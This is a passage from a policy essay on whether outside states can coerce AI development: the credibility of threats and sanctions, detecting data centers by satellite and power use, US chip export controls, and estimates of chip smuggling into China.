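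Leverage is weakest against a target that thinks its survival is at stake. Suppose a state believes that halting its main AI project would give a rival an even chance of destroying it, and that continuing would remove the danger. If destruction counts as a loss of 1,000, defying the outsider avoids an expected loss of 500. A penalty of 100 can't outweigh that, even with certain detection, certain punishment and perfect assurance. The outsider might never dare to inflict a penalty large enough to do so.

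Fear for survival can affect the outsider too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers governments that expect the United States to gain overwhelming power through AI and use it to end their independence. Such a government might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent that. This would make its threats easier to believe, but it would also give the target more reason to suspect that the government intends to attack whatever the target does.

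### Leverage from the center of a network

Some states' position in an economic network gives them both good information and the power to impose a heavy penalty. Farrell and Newman argue in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) that networks of money, information and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because businesses save money by using the same intermediaries as everyone else. One of their examples is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

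A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer can see everyone. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In the inequality, watching raises *d* and cutting others off raises L.

Having a hub on its territory isn't enough for a government to cut others off from it. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union had no financial regulator comparable to the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it could exclude banks from the system only when its members agreed unanimously. The United States had the institutions but needed its allies' agreement. American agencies could collect a great deal of information from internet traffic even when allies objected, but the government had no comparable legal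 means of making American internet companies cut other countries off. So an outsider may be able to monitor activity through a hub without being able to block access to it.

Farrell and Newman contrast these networks with the oil market, which has enough sellers that no single state controls a central point. The supply of advanced chips is much more like SWIFT because so few factories make them. But several governments have authority over different parts of that supply, so they may have to act together. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system". Containment matters because a target that can buy elsewhere loses little when one supplier refuses to sell.

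### How using leverage can shrink it

Targets look for other suppliers once they learn they are vulnerable. When the United States moved in 2018 to cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government appears to have begun seriously reconsidering its dependence on foreign chipmakers, according to Farrell and Newman. A threat can have this effect even if nobody carries it out. After Western politicians discussed excluding Russia from SWIFT in 2014, Vladimir Putin said that countries were setting up alternative payment systems and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

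In the worked example, a substitute that covers half the target's needs reduces L from 100 to 50 and the threshold from 30 to 15. Carrying out a threat may push the target towards substitutes, but a threat that is never carried out may stop being credible. Suppose carrying it out once convinces everyone that the outsider is serious, so that *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but substitution reduces L to 60. The threshold is still 30, so the outsider has gone through a confrontation and gained no leverage, though the target may be weaker.

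How quickly states abandon a hub depends on the network. Hubs are hard to replace because a competitor has to persuade many users to move at once, and a state will usually stay as long as leaving would be worse. Farrell and Newman think the United States has more to fear from its allies than from Russia or China, since European states control important hubs themselves or could build credible alternatives. Any chip embargo that relies on several countries carries the same risk, because an ally that makes essential machinery can undermine it more than the target can.

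### The record of compellent threats

Sechser gathered 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened military force if it refused. There had been little research on these "compellent" threats. Sechser found 152 security-studies articles published between 1960 and 2006 with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

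Sechser's choice of cases affects what we can learn from his record. He left out wartime threats, unspoken demands and threats against nonstate groups, so a threat aimed directly at an AI company would not qualify. He included bluffs, because a target can't be sure at the time that a threat is a bluff. He also included threats by leaders who may have intended to attack regardless, which is how some describe the American ultimatum to Iraq in 2003. Schelling thought compellence needs a deadline, but few of the threats had an explicit one, because leaders generally prefer to keep their options open.

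Scholars also disagree about which threats count as compellent. The United States saw its threats against China in the 1950s as defending Taiwan, but critics of an earlier dataset argued that China saw them as forcing it to accept a divided country. Sechser classifies a threat by whether it aimed to change the material situation or preserve it. This test would give an ambiguous result for a threat meant to freeze AI development, because the outsider could claim to be preserving the current balance while the developer would have to abandon work in progress.

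Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* reviews a book by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann that counts a threat as successful if the target met the demands without the challenger using force. They also examined partial success, where the target met only some demands. *Standoffs*, which analyzes more than 200 threats, finds that states with nuclear weapons did no better than others, even when they had more nuclear weapons than their opponents. Its explanation is that carrying out a nuclear threat would harm the challenger too much for the threat to be believable when the challenger's own survival isn't in danger. The inequality gives the same result. With the other values as in the starting case, a penalty of 1,000 with a 10% chance of being carried out doesn't outweigh even the smallest gain.

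Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, are less dismissive. They find that nuclear compellence succeeded 30% of the time, and their theory predicts better odds in some crises for a state that can inflict much more nuclear damage than its opponent. On either view, the ability to cause terrible damage has not reliably produced obedience. Neither finding gives the odds that a threat against an AI project would succeed. States choose when to make threats, so the recorded cases aren't a random sample of the demands they might have made.

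### The record of sanctions

The best-known count of economic sanctions found a similar success rate, but it is more fiercely disputed. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 and judged 40 of them successful, or about 34%. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the same 40 and accepted only five, which lowers the success rate to about 4%. Pape concluded that force had settled 18 of the others, directly or indirectly, that eight lacked evidence that the target had made the concessions, that six weren't economic sanctions, and that three were indeterminate.

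Much of the gap comes from what each side wants to measure. Pape asks whether sanctions can achieve political goals without force, so he doesn't count a case in which sanctions weakened a state before an army defeated it. That test is reasonable for someone who wants an alternative to war, but too strict for someone deciding whether to add sanctions to other pressure, a question Pape sets aside. The political scientist David Baldwin would count any sanction that harms the target as at least partly successful. Pape objects that such a test makes failure impossible. Elliott defended the original study in 1998, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Hufbauer and colleagues later extended their work to 174 case studies in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*.

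The count also misses some successes. If a state gives in to a threat of sanctions, the sanctions are never imposed, so a list of imposed sanctions leaves the case out. The targets on the list are disproportionately stubborn. Pape's reasons for expecting failure still apply to them. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than obey foreigners, modern governments find substitutes, and rulers shift the hardship onto groups that don't support them.

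The definitions in Pape's article may be its most useful part for AI. Economic sanctions try to reduce a country's overall prosperity until its government changes policy. A strategic embargo denies an adversary particular goods in order to prevent or delay improvements in its military strength. Chip export controls mostly resemble a strategic embargo, which can succeed by delaying the target even if the target's policy doesn't change. The poor record of sanctions is therefore weak evidence against withholding chips to delay a target, but it is good reason to doubt that a chip shortage will make a government change policy.

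### Making promises believable

A coercer's promise to stop can be harder to believe than its threat. Schelling compares telling someone to stay where they are with telling them to move back a mile. Someone who stays put can see that the coercer is keeping its promise every day that nobody shoots, but someone who moves back might face a demand for another mile. An AI developer that gives way to a rival has particular reason to worry about further demands, because each month of delay leaves its country less able to resist the next one. Automated weapons could add to the problem. Lonergan warns that AI may deliver a punishment too quickly for anyone to call it off, or make decisions that people can't easily reverse.

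A government may also make a sincere promise that becomes worthless under the next government, or once the same people have far more power. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. For example, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included relief from sanctions, but in May 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement and reimposing sanctions.

Patell and Guest focus mainly on assurance in the other direction, from the country that leads in AI to rivals that might attack before its lead becomes decisive. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. Because a state can easily promise this without meaning it, they turn to costly signals, which are actions whose cost reveals a state's intentions or changes its incentives.

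| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk costs | Immediately, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Immediately, but it can recover them by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party |

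Suppose an aggressive state would gain 100 by dominating its rivals. Once it has spent 60 on a sunk-cost signal, it ends up with 40 if it dominates them and −60 if it doesn't. The difference is still 100, so the signal doesn't change its choice. Installment costs fail for the same reason. A penalty of 60 for breaking the promise reduces the gain to 40 but doesn't remove it. To remove the gain, the penalty has to be at least 100, and Patell and Guest's formal model gives the same condition. They add that a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger.

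The historical evidence for costly signals is also mixed. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a dissertation based on more than 124,000 archival documents, catalogs American presidents' compellent threats and military mobilizations since 1970. Its results cast doubt on theories about tying hands, sinking costs, reputation, and assurances.

Rivals are easier to reassure if they are unsure that they are in danger. They may doubt that AI can give anyone decisive power, that the United States is on course to get that power, or that it would use that power against them. A government that gives each of these claims an even chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, puts the danger at one in eight. A modest signal might then be enough to keep that government from attacking.

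Patell and Guest's most concrete proposal is for the United States to place many chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. The arrangement could last indefinitely because the chips would remain useful throughout. It would also give another state the physical control that outsiders otherwise lack. The number of chips would be hard to settle, since placing enough abroad to restrain an aggressive government might be politically impossible. A sufficiently powerful United States might also try to take the chips back by force, though it would then have to attack its intended victim and the host country at the same time.

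## What an outsider can see from a distance

A threat deters only if the outsider is likely to notice defiance. For AI development, that means finding out whether a site exists, how much computing power it holds, whether its chips are training a model, and what sort of model the training will produce. An outsider can usually establish that a very large site exists and estimate its computing power to within about a factor of two. It is much harder to work out whether the site is training a model, and what sort.

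### Satellite and infrared images

Commercial satellites can photograph a data center without the owner's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists what analysts look for: rows of backup generators, an electrical substation, cooling equipment and a large, flat, pale roof. A building of that size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

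Pictures are most useful during construction. On April 21, 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when the permits covered 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

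Once a site is finished, the roof hides the racks, and cars outside show only that staff are there. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers without other leads or monitoring their operations.

Burying a site doesn't hide the work of building it. Defense One (2021) reported that when Iran was building a centrifuge hall deep inside a mountain near Natanz, analysts followed the construction workers and estimated that the hall was 18 to 24 months from completion. The same year, a researcher discovered a field of Chinese missile silos near Hami, and satellite pictures published by the Carnegie Corporation of New York show the silos under construction. Data centers are harder to identify because they look much like other large industrial buildings while they are being built, whereas missile silos have no everyday use and analysts already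 knew that Natanz was a nuclear site.

Infrared sensors can show whether a site is running, because they measure heat and nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. This could help an outsider confirm that a whole campus has shut down, but the heat is the same whatever the chips are calculating.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that water would probably hide the heat of a working seabed data center from infrared sensors, unless the water was shallow and calm. They still think the seabed is an unlikely hiding place. Large training runs need constant repairs. Over 54 days, the 16,384 H100s training Meta's Llama 3 suffered 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Construction would also attract attention, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary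 power cables, and commercial ships carry transponders. Teague and colleagues expect a state to choose an underground site or one disguised as ordinary industry instead.

### Power, cooling and the number of chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting and measuring its cooling units and their fans. For Colossus, this gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. According to TechSpot, the estimate can be off by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn.

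Substations can give a closer estimate of a site's power. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations at Colossus, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third was about the same size as the 150-megawatt one, which suggested a total of 308 megawatts. The estimate would have been less accurate without the utility's figures.

Even an exact power figure leaves the number of chips uncertain. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing equipment at Amazon's New Carlisle campus draws about 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2's draws less than 0.9. At Colossus 2's ratio, the 626 megawatts that powered New Carlisle's 471,000 H100-equivalents last winter would have powered about 740,000.

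Suppose an outsider knows that the figure is 471,000. At 40% of peak speed, the whole site performs

471,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second

and completes a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 530,000 seconds, or six days. If a satellite passes every 90 days, the site could perform about fifteen such runs between pictures, or a single run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It could also spend the whole time answering customers' questions. The roof, the fans and the substation would look the same in each case, so the picture shows what the site could do but not what it does.

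Data centers can also be hard to identify from electricity records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a data center's demand as high, continuous and flat, but cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts. A foreign outsider would also need the utility's cooperation, or a spy, to get the records.

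### Chip sales and customs records

An outsider can also count chips before they go into data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips from the factory to work better than searching for secret data centers, because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips. A lost chip is hard to find because it can't be told apart from other computer hardware at a distance.

Sales records show who owns AI chips much better than they show where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But the sites it had located held only 15% of the total, a share that has since roughly tripled. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

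Customs records leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Even the low estimate would be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in ten days if someone gathered the chips in one place. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* says American enforcement is very hard because officials have no baseline of where chips and data centers are.

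Procurement notices sometimes reveal who wants the chips and why. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related notices that China's military published over three years. The notices show the military acquiring advanced American chips, as well as models trained on American computing power or distilled from American models. This evidence is easy to lose, because a buyer with something to hide can stop publishing notices.

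### Telling training from other work

Software can recognize AI training quite well when it has data from inside the data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They used the cluster's power consumption and network bandwidth, and the processor and memory use of individual machines. Cooperative cloud providers can supply all of this data, but an outsider usually can't get it. No one has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises training as something else, and their accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers.

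When training is rare, many of the alarms from a classifier with 95% accuracy will also be false. Suppose an outsider checks 100 clusters, five of which are training, and the classifier gets 5% of each kind wrong. It will flag about five clusters that are training and about five that aren't. Half the alarms will be false, which is a serious problem if the outsider plans to punish whoever sets one off.

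*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often detection based on power use alone would mistake other heavy computing for training. Smaller training runs don't stand out by their power use. Training BLOOM, an openly released language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is ordinary for a commercial building.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* considers fitting data centers with tamper-detecting meters that would measure each chip's energy use and the traffic between chips. Even these meters could not show what the chips were computing, and an outsider watching by satellite has only a much cruder version of the same information.

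Inference clusters exchange more data over the internet than training clusters do, which gives an outsider another clue to what a site is doing. An outsider would have to tap the cables to measure this traffic, and encryption would hide everything except the volume, timing and destination of the data. That kind of access is realistic for a major power. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, describes China intercepting data in transit around the world. But light traffic doesn't prove that a site is training a model. A developer running thousands of copies of a model on its own research would also send little data outside, and one that wanted to hide a training run could generate dummy traffic.

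### Published models and intelligence

A published model is the easiest way to learn what a developer has achieved, since anyone can test it. Some developers also describe the training. The chip count and dates that Meta gave for Llama 3 imply about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 54 days if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, a figure that satellites could not have supplied. However, outsiders get this information only after the training, and only if the developer releases the model or describes its training.

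In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on features of the chips or on devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Intelligence is the only layer they list as something a state may be able to do alone. They call its effectiveness unclear and note that third parties would find its results hard to check, which matters to an outsider who needs allies to act on them. They treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers.

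A well-placed person could answer all four questions, including what the model is for. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make human sources more important. According to the paper, technical collection will become cheap and widely available, but AI will also fill the information environment with noise and disinformation.

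An outsider could also steal a model's weights. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report which found that neither data centers nor AI laboratories were secure enough to keep a determined state from doing so. A state that stole the weights could test the model for itself, but it would also have the model, so theft is a poor way to verify restraint.

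### How well could a hidden data center be found?

Many sites aren't hidden. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy group SCSP, counted more than 250 AI data centers built or announced in China by mid-2024. A site that appears in no announcement or permit is harder to find.

One of the few public tests used a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, because of their cooling equipment.

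| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Very, on a building of only about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

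This is a single study of sites that nobody was known to be hiding, and intelligence agencies may do better. But false alarms could be a problem. If a country had a million buildings of the right size and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have a thousand false leads to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state actively hiding its chips could have secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 290 days at the bottom of that range and 29 at the top. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they wouldn't make a treaty depend mainly on it, because a state could mix AI chips in with other computers.

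The number of missing chips also limits how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, so a hidden cluster could contain at most about a million chips.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic, but it assumes much more cooperation. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China regulate AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, using customer records and each other's auditors. An outsider acting alone would not have China's help or records.

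Even a very small missing share can be a lot of computing power by the time such a deal begins. In the comments on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a reader quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. The reader puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Colossus 2 holds now. The estimate doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

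### The observability argument

These gaps are a particular problem for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's term for rivals deterring each other from building superintelligence by threatening each other's projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires rivals to know how close a project is to superintelligence, and that they probably won't know.

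According to this argument, chips and data centers are poor measures of progress because better algorithms and more efficient uses of data leave no physical trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less money and using much less infrastructure than American developers. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress may also come too fast to observe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a takeoff that lasts minutes, hours or days. At least a dozen laboratories are developing frontier models in the United States alone, so there are also many places to watch.

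Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI project could be disastrous. In one of AI Frontiers' examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistakes this for an attempt to build superintelligence quickly, and begins sabotage. In another, American agencies miss a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first. Better spying would reduce both errors but might also cause a crisis, because an intelligence agency that can watch a rival's project closely can probably steal from it too.

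The DeepSeek episode is good evidence that an outsider who counts a company's chips can badly misjudge its next model. But DeepSeek was a known company that published its work, so we can infer little from its success about whether a state could build superintelligence in secret.

Defenders of deterrence can reply that a new idea isn't dangerous until someone has developed it, and that developing it would take a large automated research effort. Many thousands of copies of a model would have to design, train and test their successors. That work would use a large number of chips for months, giving rivals time to notice.

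Modeling by the AI Futures Project gives this reply some support. The group's best guess is that a developer with a tenth of the computing power would go through an intelligence explosion, the stage in which AI rapidly improves AI, about six times more slowly (with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times). If the process took six months on a leading developer's fleet, a hidden project with a tenth of the chips would need about three years. If that project had a 5% chance of exposure each month, independent of the months before, its chance of exposure would be 26% over six months but 84% over three years.

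Astral Codex Ten reports a still longer estimate, that a project hiding 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate assumes governments also agree to hold back algorithmic progress, so it would be too reassuring for a world without such an agreement.

The reply is much weaker when the project belongs to a leading developer, which has no need to hide because its sites are already large and busy and give off a lot of heat. A rival could watch them for six months and see the same thing whether the chips were serving customers or building a successor. The project's length would help the rival only by giving it more time to recruit someone who works there.

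## Withholding chips and computing power

A supplier that withholds chips can slow a developer without knowing what the developer's existing chips are doing. The longest real test of this is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which began in October 2022. The United States has no inspectors in Chinese data centers, so it has had to rely on withholding chips that Chinese developers badly want. The test is messy because successive US governments have tightened the restrictions, loosened them and tightened them again.

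### The supply chain

An Nvidia chip passes through several countries on its way to a data center. Nvidia designs it in the United States. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of Nvidia's chips and packages them by joining the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. The memory comes mostly from South Korea, and the most advanced lithography machines in TSMC's factories come from the Dutch company ASML. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, a chip may then go through several rounds of testing, and sometimes more than one journey, before it reaches the customer.

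The United States has the strongest position in chip design. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, attributes US leverage over chips to the American technology in the most advanced designs. The US government uses foreign direct product rules to extend its licensing to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, added more of these rules in December 2024, along with restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.

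A ban on selling finished chips takes effect at once, but the buyer can look for smugglers or rent chips in another country. The American controls also restrict sales of memory and chipmaking machines, which takes years to hurt but holds back the industry that would otherwise replace the missing chips. The argument over whether the controls work is largely about whether these restrictions slow that industry enough to keep the chip ban effective.

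### The controls from 2022 to early 2026

BIS defined the chips it restricted in October 2022 by their arithmetic speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. That definition covered the A100, then widely used for training. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but almost the same arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS changed the definition.

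BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set much stricter limits on chips' arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. Inference depends heavily on memory, so the H20 may serve a finished model better than an H100. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the unit measures arithmetic, so the figure understates what they can do for a company with many users. A designer can comply with a limit on one property of a chip by reducing that property, and Nvidia found a legal product under both definitions.

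The Biden administration tried much broader controls in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models and required licenses for chips worldwide. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a tiered system, with 18 countries in the top tier and limits on how many chips some other countries could receive. Before the May 15, 2025 compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded it in November 2026. This also ended the control on weights, so this attempt to apply export law to the weights themselves was never tested.

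In January 2026 the US government loosened the controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced default refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. The conditions in the Federal Register cap a product's shipments to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely. The US government also collects a 25% tariff.

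The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, had argued against these sales. It calculated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20 and that Chinese laboratories could use it to build supercomputers close to the best American ones, at roughly 50% higher cost. License approval has remained an obstacle, though. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

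### The rule on rented chips

Until late 2026, Chinese developers could often rent time abroad on chips they could not import. A Chinese company needed a license to get its own chips wherever it operated, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May. But a Malaysian data center could buy the chips and sell the company time on them. BIS had advised that the export rules did not cover such a service because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

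The rule that BIS released on November 16, 2026, in effect since November 19, requires a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. It also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

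989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and 12,000,000 / 15,800 gives about 760 chips. The limit is low enough to catch large inference services as well as training.

The rule applies even to chips that are already installed, because BIS treats a switch to a restricted customer as a new transfer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also covers customers who train or provide models on behalf of a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data center won't answer questions about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a violation. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses whatever their purpose, unless the recipient is American. Holland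 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

An American supplier can thus influence a data center in Malaysia without having staff there, because the operator will want more chips next year. The Malaysian government can strengthen or weaken that influence. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. It also reports that the US Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

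Several gaps remain. ChinaTalk reads the rule as leaving out data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could still rent computing power in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The rule also exempts systems used only to rank or recommend content. That exemption may be very large in practice, since DayOne, which runs the two biggest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. Finally, the rule counts computing power at one data center or across linked ones. A company might rent 700 chips at each of many separate sites, and BIS would have to show that the sites were working together.

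The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but that Congress has not passed it. A data center operator with a lot of money at stake has good reason to challenge the rule in court.

### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 combines two calculations. The first estimates how many chips were diverted from the legitimate supply chain. Epoch AI collected indictments and news reports covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the figure to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators find 25% of the total, with a plausible range of 10 to 80%. This gives 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

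The second calculation starts from China's gray market. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by what each sells in a year and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The result is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the two estimates to get its published range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is narrower than either estimate's own, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. Epoch AI acknowledges that both sets of evidence probably include some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty may be wider.

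Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a very wide range. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's second calculation used CNAS's marketplace method and some of its figures, so the Epoch AI and CNAS estimates are only partly independent.

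Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the smuggling that Epoch AI could document. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through another company. Diario TI reports that the indictment describes replica servers used to fool inspectors, and that the defendants are presumed innocent. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at its sites. If smuggling depends on a few operations of this size, catching one would reduce it substantially, but any estimate that misses one would be far too low.

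Customs data suggests that the trade is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling the controlled chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese government does not help with enforcement, and American officials have to stop the chips before they arrive.

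### Estimates of China's computing power

ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress both estimated China's total in 2026 and reached quite different figures.

| Estimate | Total, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | More than a third |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for 2027 | 8.8 million | 2.8 million |

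ChinaTalk reached its estimate of 2.8 million in two ways. One analyst added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity. Another estimated how many chips China's AI industry would need for the work it does. The match provides limited reassurance because the second analyst admits to a good deal of guesswork, and ChinaTalk would be shocked if the shared figure were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

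The Institute's estimate of 4.6 million chips for 2026, which the Russian technology site ServerNews reports, is near the top of ChinaTalk's range. The two roughly agree on rented chips. The Institute counts a million, and ChinaTalk's figure, a little over a third of 2.8 million, is about the same. They disagree about the chips inside China, with about 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's estimate and 3.6 million in the Institute's. Some of that difference may be real growth, because the world's stock is growing very quickly and the two estimates describe different months. The rest comes from how each analyst treats smuggling and Chinese production, which nobody outside can count directly.

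ChinaTalk's newer model, from November, puts the rented share at about a fifth, but this doesn't mean that Chinese companies are renting less. The model estimates their rented capacity at 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a third of China's total capacity in clusters large enough to train leading models. Three data centers in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. So the United States can most easily watch and restrict the computing power that China uses outside its territory.

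### What a sixteenfold advantage is worth

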